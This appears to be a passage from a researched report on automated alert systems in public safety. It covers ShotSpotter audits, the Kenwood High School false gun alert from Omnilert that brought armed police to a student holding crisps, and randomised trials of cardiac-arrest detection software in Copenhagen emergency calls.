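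In Chicago, the alert then appeared on screens in district police centres and on officers' phones. An analyst at the centre reported it to the city's emergency communications office, which sent a patrol car. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) quotes the police order for this step, which called for immediate dispatch with the priority of a gun crime in progress. The analyst therefore had little discretion to question the label.

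### What officers find

Chicago police answered 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. The Inspector General found that 4,556 of them, or 9.1 per cent, led to a report of a probable gun crime. The share was 10.9 per cent among the 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome.

New York's figures are similar. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, found that police confirmed between 8 and 20 per cent of alerts as shootings in the months it sampled. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts, confirming 122 as shootings and classing 47 as unfounded, for example because the noise was firecrackers. They found no evidence of a shot for the other 771.

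SoundThinking objected to both audits. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, it argued that the Inspector General had examined how the police used the tool rather than how well it worked, and had relied on incomplete data. The company also said the New York audit used the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site.

These replies rest on a fair objection that finding no evidence of gunfire doesn't prove nobody fired. A revolver keeps its spent casings, some shooters pick theirs up, and officers searching a dark street miss others. New York's precision in June 2023 could therefore have been anywhere from 13 per cent, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95 per cent, if every one was real. The audit's evidence can't narrow that range, so it can't support a claim by the company that the true figure was 95 per cent.

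Follow-up searches narrow the range a little. *FY21 - SPI ShotSpotter Expansion Evaluation*, a federally funded study of the system in St. Louis by Mares, Murphy and Maier, reports that 28 per cent of incidents yielded evidence once follow-up searches were counted. Murphy and Maier work for the city's police. The figure holds for a zone of about one square mile that the city added in March 2025, where police went back after nearly every alert. For the city as a whole, it seems to be wrong, because the evaluation adds the 6.1 per cent of incidents that the first response confirmed to the 22.2 per cent of follow-up searches that found something, although police made such searches for only a minority of incidents. Adding the number of cases instead gives 3,062 plus 3,713 out of 50,371 incidents, or about 13 per cent.

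Supporters also argue that residents report very little gunfire. Mares and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20 per cent of it prompts a 911 call. But researchers who reach such a figure by comparing calls with alerts have to assume that the alerts were gunshots. Residents had called 911 about 89 of New York's 122 confirmed shootings. The other 33 are the best evidence for the system, because the police might not have gone to them without it.

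The microphones miss shootings too. The system keeps a record of the sounds it dismisses, so St. Louis could check for missed shootings, which the alarm centres in the previous section mostly cannot do. Between January 2021 and September 2025, the system dismissed 168,554 sounds and passed on 68,010. Mares and colleagues searched both sets for sounds near the times and places of known killings. In the zones they checked, 94 of 144 outdoor homicides matched an alert. Nineteen matched a dismissed sound, though some of these matches may be coincidences.

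### A contract that penalises only missed shots

New York's contract does not measure precision. Since March 2022 the company has had to score at least 90 per cent on this formula:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings dismissed as other noise)

Every alert, true or false, counts in the company's favour. In Manhattan in February 2022, the month before the target took effect, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and dismissed 5 others. Its score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78 per cent. If it had also sent 165 false alerts for firecrackers, its score would have been 270 ÷ 300, or 90 per cent.

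SoundThinking owes the police a credit worth two weeks' fees for a borough if it falls short there in two months of a quarter, but it owes nothing for false alarms. It therefore gains by passing on doubtful sounds, whereas an alarm company may gain by closing doubtful alarms. Brad Lander, then New York's comptroller, later refused to register a contract renewal that raised the price to $85,097 per square mile a year. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* cites the audit's finding that the terms gave the company a significant incentive to over-report.

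The New York police rejected the use of confirmed shootings to measure performance. They argued that later investigation may confirm more alerts, but they do not collect data on how many.

### Whether fewer people are shot

Many police forces buy the system to reduce gun crime. Piza and colleagues tested whether it does in Kansas City, Missouri, which installed microphones over about 3.5 square miles in October 2012 and never changed the area. They compared the covered streets with street segments elsewhere in the city, weighted so that together they matched the covered streets on earlier shootings, arrests, poverty, population and other measures. They counted what happened on both sets of streets through 2019.

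| Kansas City after installation | Streets with microphones | Weighted comparison streets |
|---|---|---|
| 911 calls about shots fired | 5,665 | 7,286 |
| Items of ballistic evidence | 476 | 365 |
| Guns recovered | 1,939 | 1,744 |
| Fatal shootings | 107 | 108 |
| Non-fatal shootings | 389 | 395 |
| Gun assaults and robberies | 1,768 | 1,784 |

The differences in calls and ballistic evidence were statistically significant, and the difference in guns was borderline. Police collected more casings, but about the same number of people were shot. Calls may have dropped because there was less gunfire, or because residents had begun to rely on the microphones to report it. The system did not make police more likely to solve shootings in either Kansas City or Chicago.

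Chicago was harder to study because it added microphones in stages, from about 3 square miles in 2012 to more than 100 by 2018. When Piza and colleagues compared streets, they found more violence where the city had installed the system, with an average of 15.6 extra fatal shootings and 77.5 extra non-fatal ones per stage. In *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024) compared whole police districts and found no effect on fatal or non-fatal shootings, although police recovered more guns. Microphones have no obvious way of causing shootings, so the extra violence in the street comparison probably reflects where Chicago chose to put them.

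A few studies elsewhere have found a reduction in gun crime. Connealy and colleagues cite a 46 per cent fall in serious gun assaults in Cincinnati and a 24 per cent fall in violent gun crime in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. In the new St. Louis zone, gun assaults fell by about 40 per cent relative to a neighbouring area. That estimate is based on about six months of data and 28 assaults, and the fall was not statistically significant for outdoor gun assaults, the kind the microphones can detect.

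Faster help might save lives even if the number of shootings stays the same. In June 2023 New York officers reached ShotSpotter alerts in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, counted from the moment the police received them, and outdoor shootings reported to 911 in 5 minutes 28 seconds. The police say the advantage is larger than this, because people hesitate before they call. A study of 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey, which Piza and colleagues review, found that police and ambulances arrived sooner when there was an alert. Officers drove 36 per cent of victims to hospital themselves after an alert, compared with 4 per cent after a 911 call. Even so, the difference in deaths was not statistically significant.

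### What happens to everyone else's calls

Each alert occupies a patrol car that could be elsewhere. New York's auditors found that officers spent 427 hours in June 2023 at alerts they could not confirm, measured from their arrival to the end of their first investigation. If two officers attended each alert, the working time was twice that. In a partly randomised trial in Philadelphia, which used another vendor's equipment, police responses to gunfire around the sensors rose by 259 per cent, but confirmed shootings did not rise significantly.

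The economists Topper and Ferrazares found that Chicago police became slower to respond to other emergency calls after the city installed ShotSpotter. Mares and colleagues looked for similar delays in St. Louis. The new ShotSpotter zone received about 18 more gunfire calls a week, many of them at night, when the fewest officers are on duty. Compared with the neighbouring area, the wait for a car was almost nine minutes longer for gunfire calls, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Officers took nearly four minutes longer to travel and spent almost five minutes less investigating.

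Mares and colleagues conclude that the system did not disrupt the overall response to gunfire, and they suggest more officers on night shifts. But their figures cover only calls about gunfire and leave out other calls made during those hours, such as those about robbery or domestic violence, so the St. Louis study cannot settle the question that Topper and Ferrazares raised.

### What officers expect when they arrive

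A ShotSpotter alert gives officers a place, a time and a number of rounds but no description of a suspect, so it could apply to anyone they find nearby. A 911 caller can describe a man in a red jacket, or say that the noise might have been fireworks. Chicago's order warned officers that one or more offenders might still be there. The Inspector General saw a danger that officers who arrive knowing so little would make badly informed decisions.

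In the period it reviewed, the Inspector General could match only 1,056 alerts, about 2 per cent, to a recorded stop. The true number of alerts that led to stops is unknown because the records were poor. Officers patted down at least one person after 825 of the matched alerts and recovered a gun after 152. In one case, officers answering an alert for a single round saw a man walk out from the side of a building. They stopped him, noticed bulges in his pockets and patted him down. They found an open can of alcohol and a pipe, and arrested him for drugs.

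Officers also used alerts to justify stops unrelated to a particular shot. The Inspector General read a sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert in the records. In ten, officers gave the number of alerts in the area as one reason for stopping someone or for what they did next. In one case, a man swore at officers while crossing the road. They saw something heavy in the pocket of his hooded top and suspected it was a gun, partly because of the many alerts nearby, but found no weapon.

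False alarms can therefore do harm long after the police have left. If fireworks set off fifty alerts in a neighbourhood, those alerts may later count as grounds for suspecting its residents. No such record can build up in neighbourhoods without microphones, and Chicago had installed them in only 12 of its police districts.

### Who can stop an alert, and who answers for it

Only the company's software and staff can stop an alert before it reaches the police. In New York in June 2023, the alert came an average of 43 seconds after the bang, and police assigned a car 50 seconds later. A police employee who doubts the gunshot label can check a street camera if there is one. Otherwise, the next real check comes when an officer reaches the scene. If the force also sends drones to gunshot alerts, a drone may arrive before the officer.

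The company pays for some of its missed shots, while the city bears the cost of false alarms. An officer who searches the wrong person has to justify the search, even though someone in a distant office labelled the sound that brought the officer there. This puts the officer close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone, except that the officer still decides whom to stop.

The police can also influence the label afterwards. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal study of responsibility for AI, cites a Delaware court ruling that quotes a ShotSpotter analyst, Paul Greene, from two criminal cases. Greene confirmed that the company changed classifications "per the instruction of the customer" and that police fairly regularly asked it to search for additional sounds. A reviewer who takes instructions from the police is a poor independent check on them, particularly when the recording is used as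 trial evidence.

### Chicago cancels, other cities continue

In March 2021 Chicago police killed Adam Toledo, who was 13, in an incident involving ShotSpotter. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) recounts how the killing strengthened local opposition to the system. Brandon Johnson promised to end the contract when he campaigned for mayor, and on 13 February 2024 he announced that he would. The city planned to stop using the system by 22 September, followed by a short winding-down period. Piza had presented the research to Johnson's staff a couple of weeks before the announcement, but the team could not say how much it had influenced the decision. Piza later wrote in Vital City, a New York policy journal, that the evidence supported the cancellation.

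In August 2025 Chicago settled a class action over ShotSpotter and agreed, as a matter of policy, that an alert alone does not justify a stop or a pat-down. The settlement applies more directly to the case of the man who walked out beside the building than to that of the man with the heavy pocket, because officers in the second case cited reasons besides the alert.

Few cities appear to have followed Chicago. Piza (2024), in *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, reported that Detroit and more than 167 other places were using the system in July 2024. Many police departments do not disclose that they have it, so researchers often depend on public records requests. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) instead searched transcripts of police radio for the system's name. Los Angeles, Chicago and Saint Paul were the only cities in the comparison without an active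 contract when the researchers recorded their police radio. Officers in the other cities mentioned ShotSpotter clearly more often.

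## Kenwood High School: a cancelled gun alert that still brought armed police

Street microphones can report a shot only after someone fires it. Visual gun detection is supposed to work earlier, using software that examines images from ordinary security cameras and raises an alert if someone seems to be holding a gun. American schools have adopted it quickly. SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* cites a May 2026 survey in which about a quarter of school districts used AI to watch their cameras for weapons or fights.

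Baltimore County, Maryland, bought its gun-detection system in 2023 from Omnilert, a Virginia company. The planned 7,000-camera installation was the country's largest of its kind, according to Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023). By late 2025 the system had grown to 9,500 cameras under a three-year contract worth $2.6 million. On 20 October 2025 the software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun outside Kenwood High School. Safety staff spotted the mistake and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Seventeen minutes after that, police arrived and pointed guns at the boy who had been eating the crisps.

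### Who looks at the picture

The software searches each camera's images for people and the objects around them. When it finds a possible gun, a reviewer at Omnilert looks at the picture and either drops it or forwards it to the school district's safety staff, who look at it next. They can "validate" the alert and notify the police, or "cancel" it, after which nobody is supposed to do anything more. The software gathers the information and makes a first analysis, but the decision to call the police belongs to people who have seen the picture.

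The alert goes to principals and safety assistants in the building as well as the safety staff, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. It reports that 15 people received the one from Kenwood, five of whom worked for the school system and ten for the county police. Baltimore County Public Schools explained in its *Staff and Community Update* (2025) that recipients other than the safety staff get alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

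Other districts do much the same. The Maryland Center for School Safety surveyed all 24 of the state's districts for its *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025). Four used AI on their camera images and six more were considering it. The center noted that a person must verify every alert from such a system, and that several people receive each one "for redundancy". Staff training on weapon detectors of all kinds lasted between an hour and a day.

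### Nineteen minutes

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three friends for a lift home from football practice. His coach had given him a bag of Doritos. Shortly before 7.04 pm, the software flagged something in his hand, and an Omnilert reviewer approved the alert. The district provided the times below, except the dispatch time, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* takes from the students' later lawsuit.

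| Time | What happened | Minutes since the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 7.04 | Omnilert sends out the alert | |
| 7.05–7.06 | Two district safety officials and a county police officer who works with the schools review it and cancel it | 0 |
| 7.17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct | 11 |
| 7.21 | Police send officers (as alleged) | 15 |
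| 7.23 | The first officer arrives | 17 |

The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed its link to a video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education issued a report on the incident in November 2025. According to The Banner, the investigators found that zooming in on the boy's hand on a phone could cause a user to overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told them that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who by then had cleared the grounds.

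The report changed as people passed it on. Omnilert had sent a picture of a possible gun for review, but the first officer to arrive was answering a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Each person passed on what seemed to matter most, so the report could change without anyone lying. The picture was 13 minutes old by the time the principal reported it. If Allen had been carrying a gun, he could have been anywhere in the building by then.

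What followed is partly in dispute. Allen told The Banner that he had put the empty bag in his pocket a few minutes before police pulled up, aimed their guns at him and yelled at him to get on the ground. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the students' version, in which at least six cars and eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and officers made all four boys kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school* describes officers searching only one of the students. As they left, the students allege, one officer told them, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

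### What "over 99 per cent false" leaves out

The inspector found that the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1 per cent of them required anyone to notify the police. A year later the students' lawyers made a stronger claim, reported in WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, that more than 99 per cent of alerts "were false positives that did not require a police response". The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* omits the reference to a police response and attributes a 99 per cent false-positive rate to the inspector.

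The inspector's figure measures how often an alert was of any use to the police. It cannot give the detector's precision, the share of alerts that are true, because an alert can be right about the object and still not need the police. If a drama student carries a replica pistol to rehearsal, or the camera picks up the resource officer's own weapon, the software has worked as intended, but the safety office will cancel the alert. Most of the 99 per cent were probably plain mistakes, though. Police may also respond to an alert that is wrong. In November 2025 officers went to Parkville High School, in the same county, after an Omnilert warning. Staff moved students so that police could search the building, and the police found no threat.

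It also leaves out everything that Omnilert's reviewers stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that they discard 96 per cent of what the software flags:

- the software flags 1,000 pictures
- Omnilert's reviewers drop 960 and forward 40
- fewer than 0.4 of those 40 need the police, which is fewer than one in every 2,500 flags

On these numbers, the company's reviewers would do most of the filtering, but the district would still receive at least 99 needless alerts for each one that mattered.

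Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). Across 9,500 cameras, that averages one per camera every 792 days, or a little over two years. A principal who tested the software on a single camera would think it excellent. The number of cameras creates the problem for the safety office, which sees alerts from every school.

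That difference in experience may help to explain Kenwood. Safety staff who have cleared hundreds of alerts for umbrellas and phones know that the next one will probably be similar, while a principal sees only the few from her own school. The students allege that this alert carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent, which anyone might read as a nine-in-ten chance of a gun. But a detector's confidence score measures how closely the image resembles the guns it was trained on. Fewer than one alert in a hundred needed the police, so the chance that this one did was far below 90 per cent.

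Omnilert's *Experts Share the Value of AI Security Technology* quotes the inspector general, Richard Henry, as finding that the system "works 100% of the time". This is compatible with his report if it means that the software reliably sends pictures of gun-like objects to people. It cannot mean that the alerts are always right, and the state's school safety agency wrote that no system in its study identifies weapons with complete accuracy.

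### Why the cancellation did not hold

Omnilert's reviewer approved a picture that should have been rejected, but three officials corrected the error in about two minutes, before anyone had called the police. Somebody then started a new response based on the old picture. In the warehouse example, by contrast, the lorry driver was in danger because the response was already under way when the alert was cancelled.

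The principal could contact an officer about the alert because it had been sent to her too. Under the district's procedure, only the safety staff could validate an alert in Omnilert's system, but the procedure did not cover phone calls. The message she received "for awareness" showed what looked like a gun in a pupil's hand at her own school, which gave her a strong reason to act, and she could reach an officer directly. Once she had done so, the cancellation was recorded in one system while the emergency was handled through another. WMAR-2 News reports the inspector's warning that the district loses control over notifications once the police are involved.

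Redundancy makes this worse, for a simple reason. An alert succeeds if any one recipient notices it, but a cancellation succeeds only if every recipient does. In an invented example, each of 15 people has an even chance of seeing an alert within a minute, and a 95 per cent chance of noticing a cancellation before doing anything:

chance that nobody sees the alert = 0.5^15 ≈ 1 in 33,000

chance that everybody notices the cancellation = 0.95^15 ≈ 0.46

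So a real gun would almost never go unseen, but after more than half of all cancellations somebody would still believe there was a gun. With three recipients, the chance that everybody notices the cancellation rises to 86 per cent, and the chance that nobody sees the alert within the minute rises to one in eight. People's lapses are not independent of each other, and few who miss a cancellation will go on to call the police. But a district with thousands of false alerts has many chances for someone to do both.

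Having ten police recipients did not prevent the armed response either. A county police officer had taken part in the cancellation, and an automated notice of it went to everyone who had received the alert. The department therefore knew that there was no gun, but it still sent officers to look for one, and those officers had not seen the notice.

### A procedure that would have stopped the cars

The inspector recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same display, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district accepted all three recommendations and retrained administrators and police in November 2025. The students' lawyers want further changes. In *Omnilert Litigation*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that cancellations appear automatically in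 the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone, and that nobody may override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree.

Those proposals can be combined with a delay into a single procedure:

1. The alert goes to the safety staff on duty. Everyone else receives it when they validate it, or after three minutes if they have not decided.
2. The alert has a number and a live page. When staff cancel it, the word "cancelled" covers the picture, with the time.
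3. Anyone who reports an alert to the police gives the number. Whoever takes the call, at a precinct desk or at the 911 centre, looks up its status before sending a car.
4. A principal who thinks the safety staff are wrong rings them on a line that somebody always answers. If they don't pick up within a minute, police go, and the dispatcher tells them that staff cancelled the alert and how old the picture is.
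5. Anybody who sees a gun with their own eyes calls 911 at once, and none of the above applies.

The Kenwood timeline is a fair test of it.

| Safeguard | When it would have acted | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three-minute hold | 7.04 to 7.07 | Staff cancel in time, and the principal never receives the alert |
| Status on the picture | 7.17 | The principal opens a picture marked as cancelled |
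| Check by the police call-taker | 7.17 to 7.21 | The precinct finds the cancellation and sends nobody |
| Twice-yearly training alone | Months earlier | She may remember to ring the safety office first, or may not |

Any one of the first three would probably have been enough, but they fail in different ways, which is the reason to have all three. A one-minute hold would have run out before the staff finished. A label on the live page doesn't change a screenshot taken earlier, and the students allege that the principal sent on a screenshot. The police check works even for a screenshot, but only if it covers every route into the department. The resource officer phoned the local precinct, so a rule that bound only 911 dispatchers would not have covered his call.

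If the gun is real and the safety staff are slow, the procedure can delay the warning to people in the building by up to three minutes, which is a long time in a shooting. The hold is defensible because a validated alert goes to everyone immediately, and because Kenwood's staff took two minutes on an ordinary Monday evening. A district that cannot staff its safety office at all hours should not use the procedure. The fourth step matters for the same reason, since a duty to consult safety staff does not protect anyone if they do not answer, and the principal said she tried to reach them.

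In The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*, Dmitry Sokolowski, the founder of the rival company VOLT AI, said he did not believe such an incident would happen with his system, in which a person confirms an event before the school or a 911 centre is alerted. But a person at Omnilert had also approved the Kenwood picture before it was sent. If a vendor's reviewer can ring 911 directly, the same mistake reaches the police sooner, with no school official able to catch it.

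### Whose fault it was

In Omnilert's first account, reported in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, a spokesperson said that the image closely resembled a gun, that the company's involvement ended once the district had resolved the alert, and that the system had "operated as designed". The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, agreed that the program had worked as intended by raising an alert for humans to check. Both statements are accurate about the software, but the design also put an alert and its cancellation in separate text messages. The principal was looking at one of those messages at 7.17, so the company's part in the evening had not ended at 7.06.

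School officials said that the principal had contacted the resource officer without knowing that the alert had been cancelled, and that administrators are expected to deal directly with the central safety office. This explanation places the blame on her. She did make a mistake, and she had more freedom to act than the people Elish described in her work on moral crumple zones. Still, the inspector found that nobody had received individual training, and could not confirm that in-person training had taken place before the system went live, because the district produced no attendance logs. A district that sends a principal a picture of a gunman without training her should expect her to call the police.

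Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes the software picks out Black people, and he has asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white. The inspector found no bias, reasoning that the software does not use race or gender and analyses only a moving object. The investigators said it reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, rather than to the bag itself. Omnilert had earlier attributed the alert to the way the bag was lit.

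The inspector's reasoning does not fully support the conclusion. Software with no information about race can still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people, for example if an object in a dark hand is harder to make out in poor light. Only a comparison of false alerts across groups of students would settle the question, and neither The Banner nor WMAR-2 News mentions one in its account of the report. A finding about software also leaves open the grandfather's question about the principal and a similar one about the police.

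On 17 November 2026 the four students sued the company, the county, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County (*Allen v. Omnilert*). They allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment, negligence and gross negligence. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes their claim that officials introduced the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". No court has yet ruled on these claims.

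Some of the allegations go beyond what the inspector reported. Engel says the principal overrode the cancellation, which suggests that she knew of it, but the principal told investigators she had not noticed it. The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. It is hard to know how much looking would have helped, since the same picture had persuaded a trained reviewer at Omnilert and alarmed the principal. According to the complaint, the resource officer later texted the principal that it had been a bag of chips, with a laughing emoji, and she replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". The exchange is ugly if it happened, but it has no bearing on why the police came.

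The students want compensatory and punitive damages, and an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detection, or anything comparable, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. That order would leave the software unchanged and fix the procedures and training around it, which fits the timeline. The claim against the company is harder to predict. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, treats it as a test case for the whole industry. Omnilert can argue that customers decide who receives alerts and that trained people did cancel this one, while the students can cite the reviewer who approved the alert and the inspector's finding about the phone display.

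Omnilert now says that it is truly sorry, that the incident should not have happened and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The school district and the police have declined to comment on the suit.

### Antioch: the gun that no camera showed

Omnilert defended its false alerts by telling WMAR-2 News that it forwards anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. Its system had already missed a pistol in January 2025, when a gunman opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing a student and then himself. The city's schools had approved a $1 million contract for the system in 2023.

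Dave Fraser, Omnilert's chief executive, said afterwards that the gun had not been visible to the cameras, so the software had not failed to recognise it. A district spokesperson gave the same explanation. In May 2026 Antonyous Henin, who had been grazed in the arm by a bullet, sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* quotes his complaint, which contrasts the missed gun with Omnilert's advertised promises of "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". Henin alleges that Omnilert knew, or should have known, of limits that could make the system fail in a real emergency.

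If Fraser is right about the cameras, his defence weakens the company's case for tolerating false alerts. Making a detector more sensitive helps it to recognise guns that are small, blurred or half covered by a hand, but not a gun in a waistband or out of shot. Tolerating Baltimore County's thousands of needless alerts would therefore help only against an attacker who shows the weapon to a camera long enough before firing for two sets of reviewers to react. Such attackers may exist, but nobody has shown how many there are. David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, told Ars Technica that he had never seen one in which the problem was a lack of notification.

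Walk-through metal detectors can find hidden guns, and one of Henin's lawyers asked why cameras were supposed to be any better. Cost is part of the answer. Maryland districts told the Maryland Center for School Safety that a walk-through detector costs about $17,500, or about $100,000 for a model with AI, and that each entrance needs two to four staff. Camera software costs around $3,000 per school to set up, plus $100 to $300 per camera each year, and it uses cameras most schools already own. The Center found no definitive research showing that any of these systems reduces incidents.

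It promised a fuller assessment, including formal evaluations of accuracy and bias, in a final report due by 1 December 2026. That report had apparently not been made public by 5 December.

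## Emergency calls: what trials show about operators who receive machine advice

At Kenwood, three officials rejected a mistaken alert in about two minutes, but one case is little evidence of how well people check machines in general. To find that out, researchers have to show a machine's advice to some operators, hide it from others and compare the results. Ambulance control rooms in Denmark and Sweden have done this with real callers, and researchers at MIT have done something similar with written accounts of people in a mental-health crisis.

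### From the first question to the ambulance

A call-taker has to establish where the emergency is, what has happened and how quickly help must arrive. According to *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state*, when someone dials 112 in Copenhagen, a call centre identifies the caller's location and forwards the call to a medical dispatcher, who is a nurse or paramedic. The dispatcher questions the caller, decides the type and priority of the emergency, and sends a vehicle. If the patient's heart has stopped, the dispatcher also explains how to do chest compressions until the crew arrives.

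Many services script the questions operators ask. In the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland, nurses fill in an on-screen form, and fixed rules turn the answers into a priority. The possible results are an ambulance with lights and sirens, an ambulance without them, or a referral to other care (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*).

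Dispatchers do all this in a hurry. Norwegian rules require them to answer 90 per cent of emergency calls within ten seconds, and those interviewed for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* felt compelled to keep calls short so they could answer the next one. In Oslo, dispatchers spent a median of only 55 seconds assessing patients whose strokes they failed to identify.

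Software can now help at each step. Speech recognition turns the call into text, and language models can judge its urgency or write a summary, according to *DispatchMAS* (2025). Mistakes in the text carry over into the advice. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies and found high error rates. On simulated French emergency calls, the general-purpose system Whisper had a word error rate of 36 per cent, and a system tuned on such calls still had a rate of 16 per cent. Lee and colleagues also list helping call-takers speak with people in other languages as a potential use of language models.

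### A voice agent on the line

Some American centres let a voice agent, a program that holds a spoken conversation, answer calls, and most start with non-emergency lines. Fairfax County (2025) announced a test on routine calls in August 2025, and TechRadar's *AI is coming to 911 dispatch centers* reports that an agent from the start-up Aurelian takes calls about noise and lost wallets in over a dozen cities. An official of NENA, the American 911 association, told the Independent Tribune that emergency callers should still hear a reassuring human voice.

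New Orleans lets a voice agent answer a 911 call only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that somebody has already reported. Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, describes the script. The agent asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. If the caller gives any answer except "yes", in any language, the call goes back to the queue for a person. If the caller says "yes", the agent explains that responders know about the crash, asks the caller to stay on the line if they were in it or have more information, and says they may otherwise hang up.

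This design handles most speech-recognition errors safely, because the software transfers callers it cannot understand to a person. A mistaken "yes" is more dangerous. If a second crash happens 150 metres from the first, a confused driver may agree that he is calling about "the accident" and hang up. The city's emergency communications agency calls the tool a success. The agency records every call, so it could check how many people who hung up had something new to report.

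### Copenhagen: software that listened for cardiac arrest

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 10 per cent for every minute without resuscitation. The patient is unconscious, so the dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from a bystander's description. Copenhagen's dispatchers each meet only 10 to 20 cases a year and had been missing about a quarter of them, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021).

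The Danish company Corti built software to help operators recognize cardiac arrest. It transcribes the call and estimates the probability of an arrest from the words. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran it on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest.

| Cardiac arrests in 2014 | Dispatcher recognised it | Dispatcher missed it | Total |
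|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged it | 655 | 117 | 772 |
| Software missed it | 10 | 136 | 146 |
| Total | 665 | 253 | 918 |

The software recognised 84 per cent of the cardiac arrests, and the dispatchers recognised 72 per cent. It took a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. But only 21 per cent of the calls it flagged were cardiac arrests, compared with 33 per cent of those the dispatchers flagged.

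These were old recordings, and nobody had acted on the software's output. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the software on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The program recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. When the probability passed a set threshold, an alert either appeared on the dispatcher's main screen or stayed hidden, at random. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, write that dispatchers who saw an alert were supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. They were free to ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

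Copenhagen received 226,130 emergency calls in those 16 months. The servers were too small to handle them all, so the software processed only 169,049 calls. It flagged 5,847, of which the researchers randomised 5,242. They then excluded 4,588, nearly all because the patient had not had a cardiac arrest. That left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
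| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the main outcome, the p-value was 0.15, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15 per cent of the time.

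The software worked as well on live calls as on the recordings. Across all the calls it processed, it flagged 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. Yet it made no measurable difference to what the dispatchers did.

### Why a good detector changed so little

Part of the explanation is that an alert can help only if the software detects a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher would have missed. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had already recognised 655 (85 per cent) of the 772 arrests that the software flagged. By the time of the trial, they recognised 90.5 per cent of such arrests without seeing an alert. Even if they had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, yet Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10.

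The result is therefore weaker evidence against the software than it looks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 2 percentage points worse with the alert to 7 points better. The alert may have done nothing or prevented most of the avoidable misses. Dispatchers may also have done better on the hidden-alert calls because they had learned from alerts on other calls.

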